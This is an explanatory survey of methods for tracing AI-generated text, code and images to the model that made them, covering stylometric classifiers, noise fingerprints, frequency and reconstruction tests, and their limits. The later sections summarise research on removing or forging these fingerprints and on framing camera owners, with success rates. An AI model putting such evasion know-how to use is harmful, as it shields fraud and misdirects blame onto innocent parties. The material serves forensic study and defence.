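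Even 56% is far better than guessing, and it could help an investigator decide which company to ask first. But it means naming the wrong model almost half the time, so it would be a poor basis for an accusation. Modarres and colleagues warn against using such results as the only basis for a decision about a person.

### Why related models are harder to separate

Models from one family usually share much of their training data and post-training, so their habits are similar. In the invented example, three uses of "such as" favoured A over B by a factor of 14, because A used the phrase four times as often. If B were a close relative of A and used it 1.8 times per 500 words instead of 0.5, the same three uses would favour A by a factor of only 1.12. A classifier would need many more such differences, or much more text, to reach the same confidence.

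The measurements fit this explanation. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) reports that a classifier using embeddings identified the right family for 80.4% of outputs but the right individual model for only 49.6%. Sun and colleagues distinguished four sizes of Qwen 2.5 with 59.8% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing.

Modarres and colleagues compared related models in pairs, so guessing would be right half the time. Using all features, their classifier was right 61% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, and 72% for Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 4 Maverick. Accuracy for the two Llama 3.1 models fell to 55% after the texts were paraphrased and surface cues were removed. Other pairs were easier to separate, with accuracy of 79% for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini and 94% for two versions of Mistral Small, so a shared name is only a rough guide to how similar two models'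 writing is.

Distillation trains a smaller "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher", but it does not fully erase the difference between them. Modarres and colleagues could tell student from teacher 75% of the time for a Llama pair, 78% for a Gemma pair and 99.6% for a Mistral pair. *Who's Behind the Text?* (2026) used a different method to identify which of several models a distilled model most resembled, and found that it was the known teacher in every case tested. The two results are compatible because a student can resemble its teacher more than any other candidate and still have recognisable habits of its own.

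The smallest differences in the experiments by Modarres and colleagues came from LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a small adjustment to add to them. The researchers trained adjustments on maths problems for one Llama and one Qwen model, then applied them at seven strengths, from 5% to 100%. Using n-grams, the classifier distinguished adjusted models from the original with an average accuracy across all strengths of 60% for Llama and 70% for Qwen. When it had to distinguish neighbouring strengths, such as 40% and 60%, its accuracy was only 52% for Llama and 57% for Qwen.

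Weak evidence of this kind becomes stronger when many texts come from one source. If a classifier labels 61% of single texts correctly and its errors are independent, a majority vote over 25 texts is correct about 87% of the time. That could help with a website that publishes dozens of suspicious articles, but not with a single letter.

### Computer code

A program must follow the rules of its language and produce the right result, so models may leave weaker traces in code than in prose. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Code Fingerprints*, using solutions by DeepSeek, Claude, Qwen and ChatGPT to 2,869 programming exercises, each in C, Go, Java and Python. They kept 228 exercises for testing, so the classifier could not identify a model by memorising its solutions to those exercises.

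Their method tries to separate style from the task. A neural network turns each program into a list of numbers, h. A second network learns to extract the part that solutions to the same exercise have in common, h_task, and the classifier uses what is left:

h_style = h − h_task.

On programs without comments, this classifier was right 92.7% of the time on average, compared with 25% for guessing. In Java, the subtraction raised accuracy only from 92.7% to 93.2%. The traces included a tendency towards longer variable names in Claude's programs, while ChatGPT's programs tended to have shorter names and varied more in length.

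Comments raised the average to 98.4%. They are ordinary prose, so a model can show the same verbal habits there as in its other writing. The effect was greatest for Python, where accuracy was 85% without comments and 98% with them. Comments also helped when Guo and colleagues tested the classifier on a programming language missing from its training data. When that language was Python, comments raised accuracy from 70% to 93%. A programmer who deletes the comments before using a model's code therefore removes some of the most useful evidence, probably without intending to hide anything.

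In most categories, the classifier did slightly worse on easy exercises than on harder ones, perhaps because an easy exercise often has one standard solution that every model writes in nearly the same way.

### When the letter differs from the training texts

A classifier can fail even when nobody is trying to fool it, most commonly because the text is too short. Modarres and colleagues tested their classifier on 50-word extracts from answers they had paraphrased and stripped of surface cues. The classifier identified the right model for about 22% of extracts from the beginning or middle and 27% from the end, compared with about 50% for whole answers of at least 400 words. Classifiers need less text when it is unedited. Sun and colleagues found that accuracy on their texts levelled off after about 256 tokens. They also found that the first token alone identified the chatbot about half the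 time because models tend to open their answers differently, so cutting the first sentence may remove a useful clue.

The task affects accuracy at least as much. Modarres and colleagues trained a classifier on three collections of prompts and tested it on a fourth, which included five kinds of task. It identified the right model for 95% of answers that argued a case or gave advice and 88% of creative pieces, but only 36% of rewritten passages and 39% of texts that combined several sources. When a person supplies the content and much of the wording, the model determines little of the text. An investigator would likewise find it hard to tell which chatbot had polished a letter that a person drafted.

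Knowing the prompt would help identify the model. Modarres and colleagues averaged the embeddings of all eight models' answers to a prompt and subtracted that average from each embedding, leaving only the differences between the answers. On the rewriting task, this raised accuracy with embeddings from 30% to 49%. But the method requires the exact prompt and every candidate model's answer to it, which the investigator doesn't have.

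Classifiers lose less accuracy when new prompts are of a familiar kind. Sun and colleagues trained classifiers on one collection of prompts and tested them on three others, including real conversations with users. Accuracy in identifying which of four models wrote a text stayed between 88% and 99%.

Changing the language lowers accuracy much more. When Modarres and colleagues trained and tested a classifier in the same language, it was right 86% of the time in Persian and 84% in Chinese. When they trained it in one language and tested it in another, accuracy averaged 33% over the six combinations of English, Persian and Chinese. Sun and colleagues reached 92% on translated answers only because they had trained their classifier on such answers. If someone may have translated the letter, the investigator needs to translate the training texts as well.

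System prompts also make a model harder to identify. An operator can tell it to write briefly, avoid lists or adopt a persona, and the investigator never sees those instructions. Sun and colleagues tested mild versions by adding requests to the user's prompt. Accuracy with four models fell from 96% to 93% when they asked for a single short paragraph and to 91% when they asked for plain text. However, they trained and tested on answers to the same request, and a detailed persona would probably change a model's style far more.

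The way researchers collect samples can also produce misleading results. Żatuchin (2026), in *System Attribution in LLM Brand Recommendations*, analysed answers from five AI services to questions about gifts, companies and brands. In one part of the data, a length limit had cut off 83% of Gemini's answers mid-sentence, but very few of the other services' answers. A classifier could have learned to recognise unfinished sentences instead of Gemini's style. Żatuchin therefore used only the first 800 characters of every answer, and a classifier using character n-grams still identified the correct service 97.8% of the time. Using just 24 statistics, mostly about layout and punctuation, gave 95.8% accuracy.

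The same classifier performed poorly on answers collected with a different set-up, in which the services could search the web and many prompts asked for sources. It recognised all 120 answers from Perplexity but none of the 120 from Grok. The cause may have been the new set-up or a different version of Grok, since nobody had recorded which version produced some of the earlier answers. Either would be a serious problem for investigators, who usually don't know the settings or the version behind a suspicious text.

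The classifier's confidence also became less reliable on new kinds of questions. When Żatuchin tested it on the kinds of questions it was trained on, its confidence differed from its accuracy by about 3 percentage points on average. In a simpler test with two services, the gap grew to about 10 points when the classifier was trained on gift questions and tested on brand questions, or the reverse. An investigator who sees "95% confident" therefore needs to know whether the text resembles the classifier's training data.

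Model updates cause a similar difficulty, because companies replace their models often. Modarres and colleagues could distinguish two versions of DeepSeek V4 Flash only 67% of the time, so samples of the older version might still be useful for recognising the newer one. The two versions of Mistral Small were much less alike, so old samples could well mislead. *Who's Behind the Text?* reports that existing methods often become substantially less accurate on unfamiliar kinds of text and on later versions of a model. Its own method, ATLAS, learns the writing style of each model family and uses it to identify the family most likely to have produced the text. This is less specific than identifying the exact model, but the answer may stay correct for longer.

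Many letters also have more than one author. In one test, Modarres and colleagues had GPT-4o mini rewrite about a third of the sentences in each answer, and accuracy fell only from 81% to 78%. They counted the original model as the correct author, which is reasonable when it wrote most of the text. But if one model wrote the first half of a letter and a person or another model wrote the second, no single name would be correct, and a classifier that must choose one would not show that the letter had two authors.

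### Models missing from the candidate list

Most of these studies assume a closed set, including the main tests by Suzuki, Sun, Modarres, Guo and their colleagues and the one by Żatuchin.

Sun and colleagues also trained a classifier on five models and then gave it answers from a sixth, so every attribution was bound to be wrong. When the sixth model was Grok, the classifier attributed 82.8% of Grok's answers to ChatGPT. Consistent errors like these are more dangerous because an investigator who collected ten letters written with Grok might see the classifier name ChatGPT for eight of them and take the agreement as confirmation.

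In *Who Wrote the Book?*, Shetty, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested an open set using 325 books that ten language models wrote for the study, averaging 49,000 words each. They left out one model at a time and checked whether each method would reject that model's books instead of attributing them to one of the other nine. They also tested books by known models in genres missing from the training data.

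The TRACE method uses a second language model, the small and old GPT-2, to measure how predictable each token in a book is, rather than counting particular words. At each position, GPT-2 gives every possible next token a probability, and TRACE finds the rank of the token the author used. If four other tokens have higher probabilities, the rank is 5. If the token after that has rank 2, TRACE records the pair (5, 2). It does this for the whole book, sorts the ranks into 50 groups and counts the pairs in a 50-by-50 grid. The pairs show how often an author makes surprising choices and whether those choices tend to follow one another.

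Another version of TRACE replaces the rank with entropy, which measures how uncertain GPT-2 is about the next token:

H = −Σ p log p,

where the sum runs over every possible token and p is its probability. Entropy is low when one continuation is almost certain and high when many are plausible.

TRACE attributes a new book by comparing its grid with the grids of books by known models and picking the closest. One measure of closeness is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero for identical grids and grows as they become more different. If the distance to the closest grid exceeds a threshold, TRACE rejects the book as the work of an unknown author. The other methods in the study had a similar threshold.

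The table shows F1 scores for the methods when they had between 10 and 35 training books per model. F1 combines missed and mistaken attributions into one number, and the best possible score is 1. DETECTIVE is an earlier method that uses a neural network. Both versions of TRACE use entropy but compare the grids in different ways.

| Method | Known models | New genres | Unseen models |
|---|---|---|---|
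| N-grams | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.28 |
| DETECTIVE | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.49 |
| TRACE, Jensen–Shannon distance | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.58 |
| TRACE, alternative comparison | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.37 |

N-grams worked extremely well on known models and very badly on unseen ones, so a method's high accuracy in a closed set is a poor guide to how it will perform in an open one. TRACE's best score on unseen models is slightly higher, at 0.58 against 0.49, but that gap is well within the wide variation between the three random divisions of the data that Shetty and colleagues tried. TRACE had a clearer advantage when there were only three to five training books per model. Its better version then scored 0.67 on known models and 0.49 on new genres, while the best of the other methods scored 0.53 and 0.27.

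Both entropy versions of TRACE also scored a perfect 1.00 at rejecting books by ten human authors, while n-grams scored 0.48. The books came from Project Gutenberg, which mostly has older, out-of-copyright works, so the result may not hold for people writing today.

TRACE needs a lot of text to fill its grid. Shetty and colleagues say that adapting it to texts of fewer than 10,000 tokens is still an open problem. Such texts include letters to newspapers, which are rarely longer than a few hundred words. Shetty and colleagues also did not test TRACE on paraphrased books or books with several authors.

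## Identifying the generator behind an image

An AI-generated picture may be easier to trace than AI-generated text. A 500-word letter contains only a few hundred choices of wording, while a 512 by 512 picture has 262,144 pixels, and image generators tend to leave faint, regular errors across all of them. The best methods identify the right generator more than 90% of the time when the picture is unaltered and the generator is known, but they can fail once the picture has been posted on social media.

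### Averaging the noise

The basic method comes from camera forensics. Every camera sensor has tiny manufacturing flaws, which leave the same faint pattern in every photograph it takes. Klier and Baier (2026), in *Boon or Bane*, describe the standard way to find this pattern, which other researchers introduced in 2006. Software removes the noise from a photograph X with a filter f, then subtracts the result from the original:

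R = X − f(X).

The residual R contains the sensor's pattern, random noise and a little of the scene. Averaging the residuals of many photographs from one camera cancels most of the noise and leaves the pattern.

Marra, Gragnaniello and colleagues (2018), in *Do GANs leave artificial fingerprints?*, tried this on generative adversarial networks (GANs), then the leading kind of image generator. A GAN consists of two neural networks that train against each other. One generates images, and the other tries to tell them from real ones. A GAN has no sensor, but it passes every image through the same layers of filters, which might leave a pattern of their own. Marra and colleagues estimated this pattern by averaging N residuals:

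F = (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_N) / N.

To test a new image, they measured the correlation between its residual and F by subtracting the mean from each and then computing the cosine similarity.

For example, suppose each image has four pixels, and three images from generator A have the residuals (3, −1, 0, −2), (0, −2, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 1, −1). Their average, A's fingerprint, is (1, −1, 1, −1). Generator B's fingerprint is (1, 1, −1, −1). A new image has the pixel values 103, 97, 101 and 99, and the filter smooths them all to 100, so the residual is (3, −3, 1, −1). Its correlation with A is 8 / (√20 × 2) ≈ 0.89 and its correlation with B is 0, so A is the better match.

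Correlations in real images are usually much lower, because random noise makes up most of a single residual. But real images have far more pixels. In an image of 256 by 256 pixels with independent noise, the correlation with an unrelated fingerprint is typically within about 0.004 of zero, so even a correlation of 0.02 is strong evidence.

Marra and colleagues collected 1,000 images of the same size from each of 20 GANs and two cameras. They used 512 images per source to compute its fingerprint, then attributed each remaining image to the source with the closest fingerprint. They were right 90.3% of the time, compared with less than 5% for guessing. The main errors involved two of the GANs, which were the same network with different settings.

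In *Attributing Fake Images to GANs*, Yu, Davis and Fritz (2018) trained a neural network to learn which features distinguish images from different sources. They used 100,000 images from each of four GANs and 100,000 real photographs, all 128 by 128 pixels. The network identified the source of 99.4% of face images and 98.6% of bedroom images, compared with 86.6% and 67.8% for the averaging method on the same images.

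Yu and colleagues then trained ten copies of one GAN on the same photographs, changing only the random seed. For faces, the classifier still identified the right copy, or recognised a real photograph, 99.1% of the time. They also confirmed that two GANs with the same seed and training data were indistinguishable. Seeds made much less difference to the small language models that Suzuki and colleagues trained.

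### Why generators leave patterns

Much of the pattern probably comes from upsampling, the step in which a generator enlarges a grid of values. One common way to double a row of pixels is to insert a zero after each value and let a learned filter fill the gaps. The filter then uses different weights for odd and even pixels. If the weights add up to 1 for odd pixels and 1.01 for even ones, a flat grey area with a value of 100 comes out as 100, 101, 100, 101. The stripe is too faint to notice, but it appears in every image. Each later enlargement stretches the existing stripes and may add new ones. Training sets the filter's weights, which would help explain why two training runs leave different patterns.

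Diffusion models, which have largely replaced GANs, start from random noise and remove it in many steps. Most do this on a small, compressed version of the image called a latent, which a decoder then enlarges into pixels. This upsampling still leaves traces, although Klier and Baier cite earlier measurements in which the repeating patterns of diffusion models were subtler than those of GANs. The decoder is half of a variational autoencoder (VAE), whose other half, the encoder, compresses images into latents. Developers often build several models around one VAE, so the decoder's traces may identify a family of models but not the individual model.

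Autoregressive models generate an image in pieces, each depending on the earlier ones. The early versions that Mahara and Rishe (2025) describe in *Methods and Trends in Detecting Generated Images* generated one pixel at a time, so they needed no upsampling. Many newer ones generate tokens that a decoder turns into pixels, and these decoders may well leave traces too. Most attribution studies have tested GANs and diffusion models, so there is much less evidence about attributing images to autoregressive models.

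### Frequencies and reconstructions

A faint repeating pattern is easier to find with a Fourier transform, which describes an image as a sum of waves. Each wave has a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). A stripe that repeats every eight pixels produces a peak at one frequency, even if the stripe is invisible in the picture.

*PRISM* (Ricco, Onofri and colleagues, 2025) divided each image's frequencies into 64 bands, from coarse to fine, and averaged the magnitude and phase in each band for each of three colour channels. This gives 64 × 2 × 3 = 384 numbers per image. It then trained a linear classifier on images from six generators, including DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion 1.4. The images were 512 by 512 pixels, in a lossless format. On images from prompts not in the training data, the classifier identified the correct generator 92.0% of the time on average, compared with 17%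 for guessing.

Another approach uses the candidate generator itself. A generator can usually reproduce its own images more accurately than other images. In inversion, software searches for the input z that makes generator G produce something as close as possible to the suspect image x, and records the remaining error:

E = min_z |G(z) − x|.

A low error suggests that G made the image. However, any generator can easily reproduce a plain blue sky, so these methods have to account for the image's complexity. They also need the generator's weights, so an investigator can use them only on open-weight models.

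### Adding a generator from a few examples

New generators appear so often that collecting 100,000 images from each and retraining a classifier would be impractical. In *Attribution as Retrieval*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) propose LIDA, a method that needs only one to ten images from a new generator.

LIDA first discards most of what the picture shows. A computer stores each colour value as eight binary digits, so 173 is 10101101. LIDA uses only the last three digits, here 101. If any of them is 1, it replaces the value with 255, and otherwise with 0. These digits can change a value by at most 7 out of 255, so they contain little of the visible scene but much of the faint noise.

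A neural network turns the result into an embedding. The network trains first on real photographs, then briefly on the few examples from each generator and an equal number of real images. To attribute a picture, LIDA finds the most similar example in its collection and reports that example's generator. Unlike a company's log of outputs, this collection doesn't need to contain the suspect picture.

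Wang, Cheng and colleagues tested LIDA on two public image collections. GenImage contains real photographs and images from eight generators: Midjourney, Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5, Wukong, ADM, GLIDE, VQDM and BigGAN. LIDA was right 40.4% of the time with one example per generator and 54.0% with ten. Guessing would give 11.1%, and the best of the three other methods tested reached 22.4% with ten examples. On WildFake, which includes many more GANs, LIDA was right 62.3% of the time with ten examples.

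Accuracy varied widely around these averages. With ten examples, LIDA recognised 98.5% of BigGAN's images and 69.3% of Midjourney's, but only 23.6% of Stable Diffusion 1.4's and 13.1% of Wukong's, which is barely better than guessing. For WildFake, the researchers had merged DALL-E, Imagen, Stable Diffusion and Midjourney into one group because some models' noise was too similar to separate. An investigator would often want to know which of those four made an image.

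LIDA is more accurate when the categories are broader. It reached 88.7% accuracy when sorting GenImage's pictures into real photographs, GAN images, Midjourney images and images from other diffusion models. Knowing the category could help an investigator decide where to look next.

### Testing the decoder, then the model

Because models in the same family share a VAE decoder, *DNA* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) first uses the VAE to identify the family, then compares the models within it.

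In the first stage, DNA passes the suspect picture through a family's encoder and decoder and measures the error, ℓ₁. It then passes the result through again and measures the new error, ℓ₂. The test is based on the ratio

r = ℓ₁ / ℓ₂.

An image from that family has already come out of the same decoder, so both passes change it by about the same amount and r is close to 1. Any other image changes more on the first pass than on the second, so r is higher. Errors of 30 and 10, for example, give an r of 3. DNA adjusts the ratio for how smooth the image is and compares it with a threshold that about 97% of the family's own images should pass. It names a family only if the image passes exactly one family's test, and otherwise reports an unknown source.

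The second stage uses the task that diffusion models learn in training. DNA encodes the picture as a latent, adds known random noise, and asks each model in the family to predict the noise. For model j, the error is

e_j = |u − f_j(z, t, c)|²,

where u is the correct answer, f_j is the model's prediction, z is the noisy latent, t is the noise level and c is a caption. A separate AI model writes the caption, because the investigator doesn't know the original prompt. Every candidate gets the same noise and the same caption. DNA repeats this at several noise levels, corrects for models that generally have higher or lower errors, and picks the model with the lowest score. Some newer generators predict a slightly different quantity, but the comparison works in the same way.

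The test covered 24 models in six families: Stable Diffusion 1, 2, 3 and XL, and Flux 1 and 2. Images from Stable Diffusion 1 and 2 were 512 by 512 pixels, and the rest were 1,024 by 1,024. DNA identified the right family for 92.3% of images. Given the correct family, it identified the right model 96.4% of the time. It got both right for 89.1% of images, compared with 26.5% for the best of five other methods.

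Adding a generated caption raised second-stage accuracy for Stable Diffusion 1 from 65.5% to 95.1%. Using the original prompt instead gave 97.2%, so an investigator who doesn't know the prompt loses little accuracy.

These results look much better than those for closely related language models, which Modarres and colleagues could often barely tell apart. The comparison isn't quite fair, because DNA can run every candidate model on the suspect picture, while their classifiers used only the text. DNA is much faster than inversion but has the same main limitation. It needs each model's weights, so it cannot test a picture against a closed service such as Midjourney.

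### Recompressed and resized pictures

JPEG compression saves space by dividing a picture into blocks of eight by eight pixels and rounding off fine detail. This can erase a generator's faint pattern and add a different grid. Resizing changes the pattern's spacing, so it no longer lines up with the fingerprint. For example, if somebody shrinks a picture from 1,024 to 768 pixels across, a pattern that repeated every eight pixels repeats every six.

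Yu and colleagues measured how several image edits affected their classifier for the ten GAN copies. The table shows the percentage of face images that the classifier traced to the right source, first after training on unedited images and then after further training on images with the same kind of edit. Random guessing would be right about 9% of the time.

| Edit | Trained on unedited images | Further training on edited images |
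|---|---|---|
| Added noise | 9.1 | 93.0 |
| JPEG, quality 10 to 75 | 8.8 | 88.0 |
| Cropping, then resizing | 46.8 | 98.3 |
| Blur | 49.6 | 97.2 |
| Random mixture of edits | 19.3 | 72.6 |

Noise and compression reduced a nearly perfect classifier's accuracy to chance. Further training restored most of the lost accuracy, but it relies on the investigator knowing roughly how the image was altered. Even after this training, the classifier was wrong on more than a quarter of images with a mixture of alterations, which is probably the most realistic case.

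Tests with only light compression can overstate how robust a method is. Marra and colleagues lost almost no accuracy at JPEG quality 95 out of 100. Wang, Cheng and colleagues found that LIDA coped well with JPEG, but they tested no lower than quality 85. Wang, Chen and colleagues found that DNA's first stage almost completely failed on Stable Diffusion 2 images at quality 75. They also uploaded 100 of these images to each of three platforms and downloaded them again. They then extended DNA into DNA-R, which uses another neural network to repair compression damage before the first stage and adds a test fitted to compressed Stable Diffusion 2 images. The table shows the percentage of images that each version traced to the right model.

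| Picture | DNA | DNA-R |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 96.4 | 96.4 |
| JPEG, quality 75 | 9.2 | 75.4 |
| Facebook | 55 | 84 |
| Telegram | 20 | 92 |
| WeChat | 6 | 55 |

The second stage was much less fragile. When the researchers gave DNA the family, it still identified the right model for 82% of the JPEG images. An investigator who had good reason to suspect Stable Diffusion 2 could therefore skip the first stage. The repairs are promising, but Wang, Chen and colleagues tested them on only one of the six families.

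Frequency methods lose accuracy too. PRISM reached only 76% to 77% on two public collections, a drop that Ricco and colleagues attribute mainly to the collections' mixed image sizes and compressed files.

### Generators and versions missing from the list

Image methods need a "none of these" option as much as text classifiers do. DNA has one, and it correctly rejected 93.7% of a mixture of real photographs and images from three unlisted generators. Even at that rate, it would make many false attributions when most pictures come from elsewhere. If an investigator checked 1,000 pictures, of which 100 came from DNA's 24 models, the rates in the experiment imply that DNA would trace about 89 of those 100 correctly but would wrongly name a model for about 57 of the other 900.

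The rate could be worse for some new generators. All three unlisted generators in the test had different VAEs from the six families. A new generator that used Flux 1's VAE would probably pass the first stage as a member of that family, and the second stage could then only match it to one of the listed Flux models.

Fine-tuned versions raise the same difficulty, because public websites host large numbers of them. DNA can recognise a fine-tuned version if it is on the list. The Stable Diffusion 2 family in the test included two specialised versions, one for lettering and one for cartoons, and accuracy within that family was 98.6%. But DNA has no way to reject an unlisted version of a listed family, so it will attribute the image to a listed model from the same family. An investigator can therefore trust its identification of the family more than its identification of the exact model.

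Adding families to the list introduces new errors. The first stage accepted 98.5% of Flux 2's images when it tested only for Flux 2, but it assigned only 88.8% of them to the right family when it tested for all six, because an image that passes two families' tests counts as unknown. Accuracy might fall further with dozens of families.

### Confusion with camera fingerprints

The similarity between the two kinds of noise also complicates camera forensics. Police and courts may want to know whether a particular phone took a photograph. The standard software slides the photograph's residual across the phone's fingerprint, in case somebody cropped the picture, and calculates how far the best match stands out from the rest. By convention, a score above 60 means the phone took the photograph.

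Klier and Baier compared 51 images from ChatGPT 5 and 99 from Adobe's Firefly Image 4 with the fingerprints of 22 smartphones. No phone had taken any of the images, so every match was false. The false positive rate was 100% for ChatGPT and 61% for Firefly.

An anomaly in the corner of the AI images, where the match was strongest, caused the false matches. They disappeared when Klier and Baier used only the central 512 by 512 pixels of each picture. The study was small and used rather old phones, so results may differ for other generators and newer phones.

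They also computed fingerprints for the two AI services, using just three images for each picture size. After cropping, ChatGPT images had a median score of about 85,000 against the fingerprint for their own size, while smartphone photographs scored about 22. But ChatGPT images generated at a different size also scored about 22, probably because the model works on a different grid when asked for a different shape, so the result differs from a crop of a larger picture. An investigator therefore needs a separate fingerprint for every size a service offers, and may not know the original size if somebody has resized the picture.

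Such mistakes could be very serious. Klier and Baier point out that someone could generate an illegal picture to incriminate another person, and the standard test might wrongly confirm that it came from that person's phone. Examiners can reduce the risk by cropping pictures before the comparison, and they should not treat a score just above 60 as proof.

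## Removing and forging content fingerprints

The AI images that matched strangers' phones in Klier and Baier's tests did so by accident, but people can also plant a camera's fingerprint in a picture deliberately. Goljan, Fridrich and Chen warned in *Sensor Noise Camera Identification* (2010) that this could frame the camera's innocent owner. Geradts simulated 100 such forgeries in *Evaluating the Robustness of PRNU Source-Camera Attribution to the Fingerprint-Copy Attack* (2026). All reached the score of 60 that examiners usually treat as a match, without visibly changing the picture.

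A copied fingerprint also carries traces of the photographs from which the forger copied it. An examiner who has those photographs can look for the traces with a test that Goljan and colleagues proposed. In Geradts's simulation, a version of this test exposed all 100 forgeries at a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of innocent pictures. A standard statistical cut-off would have wrongly flagged 13%. Noise from real cameras is also messier than simulated noise, so examiners would have to set the threshold using photographs from comparable cameras. Newer forgeries made with generative AI may leave weaker traces.

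The fingerprints of AI models can be abused in the same way. An attacker can remove a fingerprint by altering an output so that it no longer points to its true source, or forge one by altering the output so that it points to a chosen wrong source. Removal protects whoever made a fraudulent letter or fake photograph, which harms the victims and hinders investigators. Forgery also harms someone uninvolved. In a March 2026 statement, the University of Edinburgh gives the example of technology companies taking the blame for harmful images that their systems did not create. Once people know that forgery is possible, a company whose model did make an image can claim that somebody forged the fingerprint.

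### Why accuracy is a poor guide to security

Accuracy figures usually describe outputs that nobody has altered to mislead the classifier. Even a small error rate helps an attacker, who can look for the errors. If a classifier misattributes 1% of images and an attacker makes 100 slightly different versions of one picture, the classifier may well misattribute at least one. The attacker still has to find out which version works, but a deliberate search can do far better than random variation.

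Researchers often test even very accurate methods only for accidental damage. *Scalable Black-Box Model Attribution for Images* (Livne, Jevnisek and Avidan, 2026) trained a small neural network on patches of 64 by 64 pixels. The network identified the right generator out of 25 for 98.9% of images, compared with 24.0% for LIDA on the same collection. A version trained on degraded images stayed accurate after compression, resizing and cropping, but was somewhat less accurate after heavy blur. The paper did not test either version against someone trying to fool it, so the results don't show how well either would work in a criminal investigation.

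### Attacks on 14 image methods

In *Smudged Fingerprints*, Yao and Juarez (2025) attacked 14 methods for identifying which model generated an image. The 12 generators were GANs, VAEs and diffusion models, and all produced 256 by 256 pixel images of faces. The researchers altered only images that a method had attributed correctly, and kept the changes too small for people to notice.

The attackers differed in how much they knew about the detector, but none had access to a generator's internals. An attacker with full knowledge has the detector itself, perhaps because its developers published it or an insider leaked it. An attacker with partial knowledge has never seen the detector but knows which generators it distinguishes and can produce images with them. An attacker with no knowledge can only apply ordinary edits and hope that they remove the fingerprint. Ordinary edits are useless for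 forgery because they don't make an image's fingerprint more like that of any particular generator.

Attackers with full knowledge removed fingerprints more than 80% of the time against 11 of the 14 methods, and those with partial knowledge succeeded more than half the time against nine. A single ordinary edit defeated six methods more than half the time, even though the edits were gentle. They included JPEG compression at quality 95, much lighter than the compression that defeated DNA, and shrinking a picture by a tenth before enlarging it again.

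The table shows results for six of the methods, in per cent. The column for ordinary edits gives results for the most damaging of the four edits that Yao and Juarez tried.

| What the method measures | Accuracy, unaltered images | Removal, full knowledge | Removal, partial knowledge | Removal, ordinary edit | Forgery, full knowledge | Forgery, partial knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features learned by a neural network | 98.5 | 100 | 78.2 | 49.0 | 99.6 | 5.7 |
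| Frequency statistics | 94.9 | 100 | 92.7 | 81.2 | 98.9 | 14.0 |
| Difference from real photographs, in frequencies | 84.2 | 31.1 | 70.6 | 68.6 | 3.3 | 6.7 |
| How quickly fine detail fades | 79.0 | 99.1 | 99.8 | 98.6 | 25.5 | 25.5 |
| Noise residuals | 66.7 | 100 | 9.6 | 13.5 | 97.9 | 0.5 |
| Difference from real photographs, in colours | 63.8 | 91.4 | 2.3 | 1.2 | 16.4 | 0.0 |

The partial-knowledge figures are probably somewhat too high, because Yao and Juarez tried six settings on each image and counted a success if any of them worked. An attacker who cannot see the detector's output would not know which of the six altered images to use.

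Forgery was harder than removal. To remove a fingerprint, an attacker can get the image attributed to whichever of the 11 wrong generators is easiest, while a forger needs it attributed to a particular one. With only two candidates, the two tasks would be the same. Attackers with full knowledge still forged more than 97% of images against four of the methods, but no more than 26% against eight others.

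When attackers had partial knowledge and had never seen the detector, the forgery rate was below 15% for 12 of the 14 methods. If an attack only destroyed the fingerprint, a method picking at random among the 11 wrong generators would pick the forger's choice 9% of the time. So against most methods, these attackers had little control over which generator the method named.

These are averages over randomly chosen targets, but a forger may care about only one target. According to the University of Edinburgh, half of the generators were vulnerable to forgery. Yao and Juarez found that the fingerprints of diffusion models and VAEs tended to be harder to remove but easier to forge, while the opposite was true of GANs. A company whose images are easy to trace may therefore also be easier to blame falsely for images it didn't generate.

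### Accuracy against robustness

Attackers with partial knowledge defeated each of the nine most accurate methods more than half the time. They defeated the other five at most half the time, but none of those five was more than 67% accurate, and three were right less than 40% of the time even on unaltered images. Yao and Juarez describe this as a trade-off between accuracy and robustness, though the most accurate method resisted removal better than several less accurate ones.

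They name a few exceptions with a better balance. One is the frequency method in the third row of the table, because attackers with full knowledge removed the fingerprint only 31% of the time. But attackers with partial knowledge removed it 71% of the time. An attacker with full knowledge could use the partial-knowledge attack, so the 31% figure probably reflects a weak attack and overstates the method's robustness.

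Noise residuals (the kind of evidence that Marra and colleagues averaged) and the colour-based method look more promising. Both held up well against attackers who had not seen the detector, but attackers with full knowledge of it defeated them too. Both also got about a third of untouched images wrong.

An investigator could apply several methods at once, since an attacker cannot be sure which ones to prepare for. Disagreements between the methods would be hard to resolve, because those that are hardest to fool are also among the least reliable on ordinary images. The attacks may leave detectable patterns that could help expose a forgery, but Yao and Juarez did not test this. They also note that an image may still be recognisable as AI-generated even when its generator can no longer be identified.

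Forgery also works on text. *Forging LLM Authorship Fingerprints with Targeted Rewriting* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested classifiers that were 86% accurate on unmodified text and found that they attributed rewritten summaries to a chosen wrong model about 61% of the time across four domains. An investigator who finds that the letter reads like ChatGPT's work therefore has to consider that someone may have deliberately made it read that way.

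### Keeping part of the test secret

An attacker who can work out what a detector measures can build an imitation of the detector and test attacks on it. SPRINT (Secret Pixel Reconstruction fingerprinting) is meant to prevent this by hiding what the detector measures. It still relies on intrinsic traces and adds nothing to the image.

The verifier first chooses a secret key. For each candidate generator, a fixed procedure combines the key with the generator's name and uses the result to select 32 colour values. An image of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 such values, one each for red, green and blue in every pixel.

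The verifier then produces many images with that generator and trains a neural network to predict the 32 selected values from the whole image. The network learns how pixels in that generator's images tend to depend on one another, so its predictions are usually worse on images from another generator.

To attribute a suspect image x, the verifier runs every generator's network on it and calculates the average squared error. For generator j, this is

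e_j(x) = (1/32) Σ (p_i − x_i)²,

where x_i is one of the 32 values selected for that generator, p_i is the network's prediction of it, and the sum runs over all 32. The generator with the lowest error is named as the source.

Here is an example with four hidden values instead of 32. At the positions selected for generator A, the image has the values 120, 80, 200 and 60, and A's network predicts 118, 83, 199 and 62. The squared errors are 4, 9, 1 and 4, which average 4.5. At the positions selected for generator B, the image has the values 90, 150, 30 and 110, and B's network predicts 97, 141, 36 and 108. The average squared error for B is 42.5, so SPRINT attributes the image to A.

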